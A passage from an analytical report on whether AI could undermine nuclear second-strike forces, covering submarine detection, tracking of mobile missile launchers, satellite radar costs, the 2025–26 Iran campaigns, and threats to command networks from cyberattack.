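Most of the assumptions favour the hunters, who detect everything within 10 kilometres, never have a false alarm, and meet no resistance. In Stefanick's case they also know the boundaries of each patrol area. Real hunters would have to keep following the first submarine they found while they looked for the others. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all five submarines within ten days, they would need a detection range of nearly 290 kilometres instead of 10.

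The assumption that the hunters start with no idea where in each area to look favours the submarines. Suppose a seabed microphone instead placed a submarine somewhere within a circle of 100 kilometres' radius. If the submarine stayed inside the circle, ten hunters already on the scene would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it in about two days. But the clue would be very valuable for only a few hours, because after one day at 10 km/h the submarine could be anywhere in an area 12 times as large.

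Searching defended waters is also dangerous for the attack submarine, because the defender's sensors may detect it before it finds the missile submarine. Stefanick uses a standard result for two random searches, in which each side's chance of succeeding first equals its detection rate divided by the sum of both rates. If the defender's detection rate were three times the attack submarine's, the defender would succeed first 75 per cent of the time. If the rates were equal and a separate attack submarine searched for each of five missile submarines, all five would find their targets before being detected only about 3 per cent of the time.

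### What AI could change in the calculation

AI could affect W by hearing fainter signals, t by providing more searchers, and A by narrowing down where to look.

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), published in *International Security* by Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, is the most recent detailed study of whether new technologies could detect fainter signals from submarines. It surveys the technologies that analysts most often name as threats. In an MIT talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez listed these as quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors, advanced acoustic sensors and lasers, and said he had made order-of-magnitude estimates of what each could add. He concluded that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the limits that matter, and that lasers and space-based sensors would need implausibly large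 advances. He found that only AI that processes passive sonar recordings could improve detection, and that the algorithms in the public literature point to incremental rather than revolutionary gains. He considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much an evolutionary improvement in detection would help the hunters. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the detection range requires picking out a signal a quarter as strong. That would be a large improvement in software, but the hunters in Stefanick's case would still need almost five months to be confident of finding all five submarines.

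Stefanick's own assessment of AI is similar. Neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) have done best at submarine detection when researchers combined them with knowledge of ocean physics, and they still perform worse as the signal fades into the background. False alarms also limit tracking. Software links successive detections into a path, and with too many false ones it begins to follow submarines that do not exist. Beyond a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power.

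Sanchez's judgement about algorithms is based on published research and could soon be out of date because AI is improving fast. The arguments about how sound, light and magnetism behave in water should hold for much longer. AI might help engineers design better sensors, but those sensors would have to detect the same weak signals.

Underwater drones could provide many more searchers. A fleet of 1,000, each moving at 5 km/h and able to detect a submarine at one kilometre, would sweep five times as much water per hour as the ten hunters in the table. It would still need about a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one particular submarine in 30 million square kilometres. Few drones could keep going for that long. Chinese naval researchers, whose work Stefanick cites, calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h, which would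 take about 12 days. Diesel engines would take it farther but are noisy. A small nuclear reactor would give it enough endurance, but the drone would then need much of the quieting of a full-sized submarine, at much of the cost.

Following a submarine with drones would be harder still. No single drone could keep up for a whole patrol, so each would have to hand over to another at a place nobody could know in advance. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to one another over 10 kilometres, which he considers generous. Covering 10 million square kilometres at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. Actual programmes are far smaller. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US Navy's large Orca drone is about five years late.

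Limits on communication also make it hard to combine data from many sensors. Software finds weak signals best when it combines the sensors' raw recordings before deciding whether a target is present, because some information is lost if each sensor analyses its own recording and sends only a brief report. But raw recordings are large, and sound carries little data under water. Near a coast, cables can carry the recordings from seabed sensors to a computing centre. A drone in mid-ocean would have to surface or make noise to send them, and either could reveal its position.

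Bruce Jones and David Victor make communication central to their September 2026 report for Brookings. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits "kill webs" (networks of connected devices that share the work of finding and attacking targets) and that stealth will matter more than connectivity. They reach much the same conclusion as Stefanick, but the two works are not fully independent, because Stefanick is also a Brookings fellow and thanks Jones for his help.

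AI might help hunters most by narrowing the area they have to search. It could combine satellite images of ports, repair schedules, crew members' phone data and faint sonar contacts to predict when a submarine will leave and which way it will go. This would not require hearing a quiet submarine in mid-ocean. Published work covers this possibility much less than it covers sensors, and outsiders cannot tell how well intelligence agencies already do it. Even with a good prediction, hunters would still have to search for the submarine or trail it, both of which are difficult.

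### The case for a transparent ocean

In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, published a design for an AI system that directs submarine hunts. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reports that the system combines data from radar, underwater sensors and sonar buoys dropped by helicopters with measurements of the water's temperature and saltiness. It adjusts the search as the submarine moves, instead of following a fixed pattern. Meng's team expects a submarine to have only a 5 per cent chance of escape.

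Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal replied for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. In Asia Times' account, they argue that such a result would require many layers of connected active and passive sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. China has been working towards such a network for years, but they see no proof that it has developed and tested all the parts. They also think the publicity is meant to show foreign navies that China intends to keep them out of nearby waters.

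The claim is more plausible for a local hunt than for an ocean search. Helicopters have short ranges and work best when their crews already have some idea of where a submarine is. Even if the 5 per cent figure were right for every submarine at sea, a navy with one boat on patrol would be in far more danger than a navy with ten, and either would be in danger only if the attacker could get its helicopters close enough.

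China is investing in undersea sensors. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer network that is to run from the seabed to space, including satellites, unmanned boats, underwater gliders, seabed sensors and a main data centre. During exercises near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China is partway through expanding its undersea power to undermine American superiority. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute takes the Chinese sensors seriously but does not think that new sonar alone will make the oceans transparent. He is more worried about what happens after an American submarine fires, because the launch could reveal its position.

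David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, expects the oceans to become transparent by the mid-2030s, much as radar exposed aircraft in the twentieth century. He argues that AI can merge data from many sources, work without tiring, and learn to predict what submarines will do. These advantages over human sonar operators should make existing sensors more useful. But the comparison with radar is weak, because radar waves cross hundreds of kilometres of air and return a clear echo, while no known signal does anything similar for a deep submarine in open water.

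His forecast is more convincing for narrow straits and coastal seas with many sensors than for whole oceans. American missile submarines have little need to enter such waters, although a Chinese think tank reported that one operated in the South China Sea in 2024.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

Long before modern AI, the United States largely knew where the Soviet Union's missile submarines were. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were", and that an American attack submarine followed any that were at sea. He believed that the United States could have done something "quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarine force at very short notice. His account is hard to dismiss, although he was describing his own navy and nobody tested this ability in war.

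The Americans achieved this by picking up Soviet submarines as they left port and staying behind them, rather than by searching the open ocean, so the formula for random search hardly applied. The method required many American submarines that were much quieter than the Soviet ones. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in late 2022.

Russian submarines have also become much quieter. In 2021 an American general told Congress that Russia's newest attack submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones, and US naval intelligence considers Russia's Borei-class missile submarines only slightly noisier than those Russian attack submarines. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its Cold War advantage over either Russia or China.

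The Soviet case also shows how late public evidence can arrive. Jeremiah's account appeared in a 2005 article, more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. A navy that learned to follow its rival's submarines today would have good reason to hide it. Stefanick is probably right that an ocean-wide network of sensors would be too large to conceal. But better software on existing submarines, or better predictions of when a rival's boats will sail, might leave no public trace. The absence of published proof is therefore much better evidence against a transparent ocean than against the secret trailing of a few submarines.

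### Grading the risk, fleet by fleet

American missile submarines are the safest. They are probably the quietest in the world, and they can hide in two oceans. No rival has shown that it can find them there, and no public evidence suggests that one will before the late 2030s. Until then, the threat to American submarines on patrol is negligible. The Columbia class will serve for decades after that, and no one can responsibly call the threat negligible as far ahead as the 2060s.

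Submarines in port are more vulnerable than those at sea because an enemy knows where they are. Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* that the Navy is looking for better ways to protect its missile submarines and their support bases. The threat in port is significant because cheap drones could make attacks there easier, but it is limited because such attacks could not end deterrence while eight to ten boats were at sea.

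Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, guarded by ships, aircraft and attack submarines. They have good reason to do so. Stefanick assumes that American submarines could detect theirs in the open ocean more easily than the reverse, and American allies watch many of the exits from their home waters. This protection makes the missile submarines harder to attack, but it ties down forces that both countries would want elsewhere in a war. Brookes (2026), the US Navy's intelligence chief, lists protecting missile submarines among the defensive purposes of Chinese undersea warfare. The threat is significant but limited, because it already changes how both countries build and use their navies.

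China's position is less secure than Russia's today. It has only six missile submarines, and in 2009 US naval intelligence published figures showing that its main class was noisier than Russian attack submarines of the time. Chinese experts believe that later versions are quieter, but there is no reliable public measurement. China's position will probably improve. Erickson (2026) notes that its submarines now carry a missile with a range of about 10,000 kilometres, so they have less need to leave home waters. China also has plans to disrupt pursuit. *China's military wants to target US undersea sensor network* (Peck, 2025) cites Chinese experts who describe several weaknesses in the American surveillance system on which any pursuit would partly depend.

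The greater danger for both countries may be a mistake in a conventional war. American submarines that entered Chinese waters to attack warships would also threaten the missile submarines there, whether or not Washington intended it. Beijing might then fear that it was about to lose those missiles and feel pressure to fire them.

Britain has only one missile submarine on patrol and France very few, so an attacker could try to follow a submarine from its base instead of searching the Atlantic. Both navies' submarines are quiet and can reach deep ocean, and there is no public evidence that anyone can follow them reliably. The threat is at the bottom of the middle grade, but a single breakthrough in trailing could raise it quickly.

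India's force is more exposed because it may have a submarine at sea only occasionally and is still learning to operate its boats. The threat is at the upper end of the middle grade if the adversary is China, which is building the sensors and submarines to look for them, and lower if the adversary is Pakistan. North Korea has no operational missile submarine. There is very little public evidence on how easily others can hear these countries' boats, so confidence in the grades for small fleets is low.

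AI's threat to missile submarines is significant but limited until the late 2030s. It is negligible for American boats at sea, and the public evidence does not support the top grade for any major fleet. The most useful warning signs would be repeated success in following submarines from port, sonar that detects slow, deep boats at hundreds of kilometres, or drones that can work quietly for months. A government that saw any of these should revise the grade at once, without waiting for proof that submarines can be found anywhere in the ocean.

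## Judging the risk to missiles on mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is far easier to see than a submarine. It is the size of a large articulated lorry, travels in the open, and spends most of its time at a known location. Its ability to move protects it, because an attacker who photographs it on a road still has to know where it will be when a warhead lands. The danger therefore depends above all on how old the attacker's information is.

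### In the garrison and on the road

In peacetime most launchers stay in garrisons, which are fixed bases with garages and workshops. An attacker can find these on satellite photographs without AI. In a crisis, crews can drive the launchers out to forests, tunnels or prepared sites, but support vehicles travel with them. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2014) describes a convoy with a mobile command post, a supply vehicle with a field kitchen, a large fuel tanker and at least one security vehicle.

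In the published models, whether an attack comes in peacetime or when launchers are on high alert matters more than almost anything else. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and concluded that Chinese retaliation was and remains "far from assured". Wu infers that China sets a very low bar for deterrence and relies on the attacker's doubt. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published after the Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, applies Wu's model to China's forces of 2025 and to a larger force in 2035. In both years, very few launchers survive a peacetime attack, but many more survive if they are on high alert at underground sites away from their bases. If American surveillance keeps improving, however, even the larger 2035 force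 would have at most 22 launchers left, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

Those results depend on assumed chances of detection, which no outsider can check. CSIS also points out that if the United States held back half its deployed arsenal to deter Russia, the attack on China that these results describe would use up too many of the remaining warheads.

Prepared sites protect mobile launchers less well than open country does, because satellites can observe their construction. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, used satellite images to reveal a large network of new military sites near the silo fields.

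Leaving the garrison also takes time. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, cites a Chinese news-agency account of an exercise in which crews fitted the warheads on the fifth day of a patrol and simulated a launch on the eighth. A rival that saw the preparations would know that its best chance to strike was about to pass. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that this could tempt it to strike first if it already believed that war was coming, even if it could not track any launchers after they left. According to Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, no country has ever dispersed its whole mobile force. A government might do so partly to show resolve, but the move could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, so leaders may hesitate until it is too late to disperse.

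### What the sensors contribute

Optical satellites take the clearest pictures, but they need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that, on average, both conditions hold about 30 per cent of the time over land. They checked a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time. Commercial operators' satellites now pass over a given place several times a day, and one operator plans up to 30 daily passes, which would still leave gaps of 48 minutes if they were evenly spaced.

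Radar works at night and through cloud, so most of the argument about mobile launchers depends on it. It has two modes. Imaging radar can produce a detailed picture of a parked vehicle but covers only a small area at a time. Moving-target radar scans much more ground and detects moving objects by the slight change their motion causes in the frequency of the echo, so it loses a vehicle that stops.

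Drones can watch one place continuously. In the 1980s the United States began work on a stealthy high-altitude drone to follow Soviet launchers in real time, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended. Long and Green consider it the ancestor of the RQ-170, a stealth drone that became publicly known in 2009. The RQ-170 has flown over Iran and Pakistan undetected, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. Russia and China have much better air defences, which a drone would have to fly around.

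Intercepted radio signals can show roughly where a convoy is. Satellites alone may narrow a transmitter's position only to an area several kilometres across, but the content of a message can reveal much more if the listener can decode it. Small ground sensors that respond to sound, vibration, heat or magnetism can detect passing heavy vehicles, but someone has to plant them, and they cover only the road beside them.

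AI connects these sources in two ways. The simpler one is sorting. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) describes satellite observation as near-persistent but says processing the vast volume of data remains difficult. Software can discard empty images and pass the few interesting ones to an analyst within minutes. It can also shrink the area to search. Each time a sensor scans a stretch of road and finds nothing, the launcher is more likely to be somewhere else, and a program can keep updating a map of these probabilities for thousands of roads at once. It can rule out bridges too weak for the vehicle and give more weight to places where convoys have stopped before.

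### How quickly a sighting goes stale

Suppose a launcher drives at 40 km/h and the attacker loses sight of it. After 10 minutes it could be anywhere within about 6.7 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the radius is 20 kilometres and the area is 1,257 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so tripling the time multiplies the area by nine.

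The area to search is much smaller in practice because a vehicle this heavy cannot cross most open country and has to keep mainly to roads. Li used a Chinese average of 0.17 kilometres of suitable road per square kilometre. At that density, the smaller circle contains only about 24 kilometres of road and the larger one about 214. A winding road or a mountain valley would shorten the distance further.

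The launcher also keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in the air. Li assumes a 14-minute flight from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away and uses an American study's estimate that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.9 kilometres. The table adds that flight time to each gap and uses his formula to calculate how many warheads are needed to cover every road the launcher could have reached.

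| Minutes unseen before the attacker fires | Distance the launcher could cover by impact | Area | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 km | 274 sq km | 8 |
| 3 | 11 km | 403 sq km | 12 |
| 10 | 16 km | 804 sq km | 24 |
| 30 | 29 km | 2,703 sq km | 80 |

With a 30-minute gap, attacking 20 launchers would take about 1,600 warheads, nearly as many as the United States has deployed. A very dense road network would roughly double every figure in the last column, and China has built many roads since Li wrote. Slower launchers are much easier targets. In Li's formula, the RAND model's estimate of three to five warheads per launcher corresponds to a vehicle moving at 25 to 32 km/h that the attacker can see until the moment of firing.

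The table shows that if software can find a launcher in a new image in three minutes, where analysts need 30, the attack takes 12 warheads per launcher instead of 80. Better image-sorting software cannot take the number below eight, because the launcher can keep moving while the missile is in flight. Predicting the launcher's route could reduce it further. A program that could confidently rule out three-quarters of the roads would cut the warheads needed by about three-quarters, although a crew that suspected this could take a route the program rated as unlikely.

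### Can radar satellites keep hold of a launcher?

Li, an arms-control specialist at Tsinghua University, examined an American plan for 21 radar satellites meant to follow Chinese launchers "from birth to death". He based his analysis on about 20 launchers carrying the DF-31, a long-range missile apparently small enough to travel on ordinary roads.

Li concluded that if the United States knew where all 20 launchers were when it fired, it could destroy them with a few hundred warheads, so mobility alone would not save them. But satellite radar would probably lose track of them. Each satellite would see a given point for about 13 minutes before the next took over, and obstacles would block much of that view. On a street with three-storey buildings on one side, the radar would have roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing a launcher. A launcher moving at right angles to the radar's line of sight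 would disappear from the moving-target display for 36 to 100 seconds. The radar could find it again on an empty road, but might follow the wrong lorry after a busy junction. Li also calculated that a cover with flat, tilted sides, which reflects less of the beam back to the satellite, could raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50 or 200.

China now has about 130 long-range mobile launchers, more than in Li's analysis. Li estimates that attacking a launcher moving at 40 km/h would take 8 to 16 warheads. If all the launchers were moving at that speed, attacking them would take between 1,040 and 2,080 warheads, even if the attacker knew exactly where each one was. That is more than all American submarines carry. Attacking launchers parked in their garrisons would take far fewer.

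The fullest published model of radar tracking is Thomas MacDonald's MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021). MacDonald designed a set of satellite constellations and simulated how often each would detect launchers. He then modelled how the searcher's uncertainty grows between detections and how many weapons it would take to cover everywhere a launcher might be. Tracking the launchers in model arsenals based on real ones would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He found that cheap or existing countermeasures would defeat even such a system, and judged it unlikely that present or future radar satellites would meaningfully threaten mobile missiles.

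MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that other scholars implicitly assume crews will operate their launchers badly. In MacDonald's view, simple changes in how crews operate would make the missiles survivable today, and technical countermeasures could keep them so into the near future. An unsigned research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* explains how this would work. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew can hide when one is overhead and move when none is. Uncertainty about the launcher's position grows with each gap in coverage. After six 10-minute gaps, with the launcher hidden in between, it could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres, just as if it had moved unseen for an hour. The proposal criticises Lieber and Press for playing down such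 gaps. Its reasoning is too close to MacDonald's to count as much of a second opinion, but it is sound as long as there are gaps.

### What newer satellites change

Whether satellite coverage will have gaps now depends partly on money, and prices have fallen sharply. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a constellation of 21 large radar satellites. Fetter and Sankaran report that it would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. It could have watched fast-moving vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time at best. Imaging a given area 75 per cent of the time at one-metre resolution would have taken 88 satellites, each costing about $1 billion more.

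The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million. Each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study. Matching all 21 would take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost only $10–21 billion, plus less than $1 billion to launch at current prices. The comparison is rough, because a small radar that takes sharp pictures may be poor at detecting a lorry doing 20 km/h. Fetter and Sankaran note that slow vehicles call for larger antennas or still more satellites, but they still expect that hundreds or thousands of small radars could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

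MacDonald's cost estimate is therefore the part of his verdict most likely to be out of date. A few hundred billion dollars for 50 or more satellites implies several billion each, and the industry has since moved towards large numbers of cheap satellites. The US Space Development Agency plans a "custody layer" of low-orbiting satellites to track moving targets on land and at sea. No government publishes how often its military radars can observe a particular road, so outsiders cannot say how long the actual gaps in coverage were in 2025 or 2026.

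Several older assumptions still hold. Optical satellites cannot see at night or through cloud, and moving-target radar loses a vehicle that parks. Hills, buildings and trees block a low-angle view, although a larger constellation is more likely to have a satellite at a better angle. The assumption that crews can always wait for a gap in satellite coverage is much less secure. A launcher in a tunnel cannot be observed from orbit, so *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* (Townsend, 2021) was too sweeping when it forecast that satellites would soon allow observation of forces anywhere, at any time and in any conditions. But a force that survives by moving between satellite passes should plan for those passes to become nearly continuous. Its survival will then depend on cover, lookalike vehicles and interference with the satellites.

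### The record of real hunts

Long and Green think that scholars have underestimated the ability to find and attack mobile missiles, because most of the relevant history is secret. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, President Reagan's government ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. It set up a well-funded Mobile Missile Task Force. A declassified history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has two pages on the agency's part in this work, but censors blacked out both. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that the Americans had located Soviet missile trains by intercepting coded radio traffic.

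This evidence shows a serious effort that had some success, but it falls well short of showing a disarming capability. The official requirement was to be able to destroy "at least 50–75 percent" of the Soviet mobile force, which would have left a quarter to half of it. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any date. They also stress that analysts need years of observation to learn where a force goes. Their best evidence concerns an opponent whose crews talked by radio.

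Long and Green are more persuasive when they argue that the failed search for Iraqi Scuds in 1991 is a poor guide to the risk. American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war, and the crews communicated by landline and courier. The launchers were less than half the weight of the Soviet ones. The forces hunting them used fighter-bombers with conventional bombs, which need a far more exact location than a nuclear warhead does. Those forces also took few risks because the Scuds did not threaten their own country. Long and Green also object that Li considered only radar satellites, not drones, intercepted signals or ground sensors.

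Bracken takes the argument about combined sensors further. During the Cold War, reconnaissance touched a target only occasionally, when a satellite passed or an agent reported. Bracken expects a "high touch" hunt in which drones, hacked computers, phone tracking, security cameras and insiders all follow the same force, while AI directs the search and passes targets to fast weapons. The breakthrough would come from combining these sources. He expects rapid progress because the underlying technology comes from companies such as ride-hailing firms, which already track huge numbers of vehicles. Launchers are harder to track than ride-hailing cars, whose drivers want the company to know where they are. But Bracken is right that a launcher crew has to avoid all of these sensors, and that the gaps in satellite coverage MacDonald describes do not prevent an adversary from tracking a soldier's phone.

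Israel's attacks on Iran have since provided the best public test. In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, a third of the force, after years of intelligence work. A larger war began on 28 February 2026. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes crews who hid their launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges, and who risked death within minutes of breaking cover. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports Israel's claim to have destroyed more than 300 launchers and considers the 2025 campaign arguably the first air campaign to succeed against launchers on a large scale. Hvylya's *Israel claims 300 missile launchers destroyed* summarises the work of the analyst Fabian Hoffmann, who credits prewar intelligence on storage bases and dispersal routes and presumes that many drones were also circling over Iran almost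 unopposed.

The hunt then seems to have stalled. By 11 March the Israeli military believed that about two-thirds of the launchers were gone (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*). Two days later The Express Tribune relayed a Bloomberg finding that the number had hardly changed in a week of heavy bombing (*Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes*, 2026). In early April American intelligence estimated that about half were intact, including some that the bombing had buried but not destroyed (Kogan, 2026, *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact*). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) concludes that nearly 40 days of strikes severely degraded Iran's missile force without eliminating it, and that nobody has a clear figure for its size before the war.

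These numbers come mostly from the attackers and vary, but even the highest loss rate falls far short of what a disarming strike would need. If a force of 20 nuclear launchers suffered the same losses, between seven and ten would remain. The surviving launchers also tend to be the best hidden, so the last third is harder to destroy than the first. The campaign took weeks, while a disarming strike has to succeed before the defender can fire. The Iranian crews also had to expose themselves repeatedly to keep firing, whereas a nuclear crew might need to do so only once.

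A nuclear attacker would have an advantage because it would not need to hit each launcher precisely and could strike before the defender had dispersed them. The 1991 war is no longer a good reason to think mobile launchers are safe. Iran's experience shows that a well-prepared attacker who controls the air can destroy many of them, though many can still survive.

### Small forces in small countries

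The longer a launcher moves unseen, the larger the area an attacker must search, up to the size of the country. At 40 km/h, the circle of possible positions becomes as large as North Korea in about five hours, and more time adds nothing. For China, this takes nearly two days. A small country also has fewer suitable roads and fewer garrisons to watch. Mountains help the attacker by confining vehicles to the valleys, but they also hide tunnels and block radar.

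North Korea is the most exposed nuclear-armed state. Long and Green list it with Pakistan, Syria and Iran as countries whose limited air defences might let a stealth drone follow launchers with live video. An attacker there could use several sensors at once and would not have to rely on satellites. Attackers found many of Iran's launchers even though Iran is much larger than North Korea. But Seoul is close to the border, so a single surviving short-range nuclear missile could cause a catastrophe.

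Pakistan has much more land, and its most likely opponent, India, has less surveillance than the United States. But Pakistan usually stores its warheads apart from their missiles, so it is most vulnerable in the first hours of a crisis. Bracken thinks that both Pakistan and North Korea have been slow to see how seriously better tracking threatens them, and how easily a full dispersal could turn a confrontation into war. A government that discovers these dangers during a crisis is more likely to react badly than one that has planned for them.

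### Grading the risk, force by force

Launchers in garrison are highly vulnerable to any state with accurate missiles, and were before AI. AI adds to the danger mainly by helping a rival notice when launchers are about to leave. The grades below therefore apply to dispersed launchers and cover the period until the late 2030s.

The threat to Russia's mobile launchers is at the lower end of the "significant but limited" range. Russia has many launchers, an enormous territory, and strong air defences that keep most drones away. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone is close to the near-perfect results a disarming strike would need.

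China belongs in the middle of the same grade. Its force is large enough that an attack would take enormous resources once the launchers are moving, but CSIS's results suggest that few might survive even on high alert. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies in which military researchers express this fear. Li warned in 2007 that if Chinese leaders believed American claims about tracking, they might mount warheads that they would otherwise keep separate from their missiles. A conventional war could also put nuclear forces at risk. Only some of the launchers for China's medium-to-intermediate-range missiles have a nuclear role, and an Iran-style campaign against the conventional ones could destroy nuclear ones by mistake.

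The risk to Pakistan's launchers is also in the middle of the grade against India, and higher against the United States or China. The risk to North Korea's launchers is at the top of the grade against the United States. North Korea is the most likely place for the threat to reach the level that ends deterrence, because an attacker could combine nearly continuous radar coverage with drones overhead and years of intelligence on a small force. Confidence in this grade is low because the number of launchers and the American ability to track them are both secret.

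AI poses a significant but limited threat to dispersed mobile launchers as a whole. This threat is more serious than the one to submarines on patrol, and it is growing faster because sensors are getting cheaper and software can already speed up the search for launchers.

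## Judging the risk to command networks and from missile defence

An attacker who cannot find every submarine and launcher might still prevent retaliation by cutting the surviving ones off from their commanders or shooting down the missiles they fire.

### The parts of a command network

The American network is the best documented, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) explains how it works. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and large radars, including ones in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, pick up the missiles themselves. Command centres keep the president informed. If the president decides to retaliate, the centres send a short coded order by several routes, including satellites, radio links to aircraft, and low-frequency signals that reach submerged submarines.

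Losing the warning sensors matters less for a second strike than losing the communication links that carry orders. Without warning satellites, a country may be unable to fire before enemy missiles land, but it will know when they have landed. It may not retaliate at all if its orders cannot reach its forces.

Satellites are among the most exposed parts of a command network because they follow predictable paths, and Hays reports that China and Russia are both fielding weapons to attack them. The United States is responding by adding satellites. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Pentagon plans to have at least 300 to 500 warning and tracking satellites in low orbit, at a cost of nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. An attacker would struggle to shoot down hundreds of satellites one at a time, but a nuclear explosion in orbit could damage many at once, and Hays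 warns that Russia may station a nuclear weapon there.

Deep bunkers are hard to destroy but easy to find. Hays notes that modern earth-penetrating weapons threaten even the Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado, and that many important sites cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs. Command posts on trucks are harder to find but, like mobile launchers, can reveal their position when they transmit. Very little information about the American ones is public.

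Aircraft provide the main backup. The US Navy's E-6B can send orders to submarines through a long trailing antenna, and its crew can launch missiles from silos if the control centres on the ground are gone. An officer on board can direct nuclear operations under classified rules. These aircraft are hard to hit in flight, but they depend on air bases and refuelling planes.

Suppose an order can travel by five routes and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one. The chance of blocking all five is 59 per cent if the routes fail independently, but 90 per cent if they all rely on the same flawed software. The attacker also has to keep the routes blocked, because a submarine can wait for weeks while engineers repair a transmitter.

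### Orders given in advance

Some governments have arranged for retaliation even if nobody is left to order it. Each British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each missile submarine, who opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The letter can reportedly order retaliation, forbid it, leave the choice to the commander or place the submarine under an ally's command, so an attacker who cut off all communication from London would still not know which instruction the commander had.

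The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s for a similar purpose. According to published accounts, leaders would activate it in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to missiles across the country. Russian officers have said Perimeter is still in service, but its present condition is secret.

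No cyberattack can alter a sealed letter, and an attacker could not be sure of disabling Perimeter. Such arrangements therefore make attacking a command network much less attractive, provided that some weapons survive to carry out the orders.

### What AI adds to a cyberattack

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Clubic (2026), a French technology site, reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but if that share stays the same, doubling the total also doubles the number they exploit.

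Repairs are lagging behind the discovery of software flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of a public list of flaws found by the AI company Anthropic's models. The list marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

AI is also finding weaknesses in cryptography, which keeps orders secret and proves they are genuine. In November 2026 Anthropic published an attack, discovered by one of its models, on some of the mathematical problems behind lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the current American standards, but the panel expects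 the attack to improve. The Record (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Governments do not publish which ciphers protect launch orders, so outsiders cannot say whether any of this affects those ciphers. Even breaking one would not be enough to prevent retaliation, because an attacker who can read orders still has to stop them from arriving or forge convincing ones.

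These findings mostly concern ordinary software, which attackers can buy or download and study. Nuclear networks are harder to reach. Hays explains that their old analogue equipment is less exposed to some modern attacks, but that the risk grows where engineers connect it to new digital parts. There are many such connections. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts more than 100 nuclear command systems in the US Air Force alone, and many conventional military networks also feed information to them. These systems and links give an attacker more ways in, but a flaw in one system will not necessarily give access to the others.

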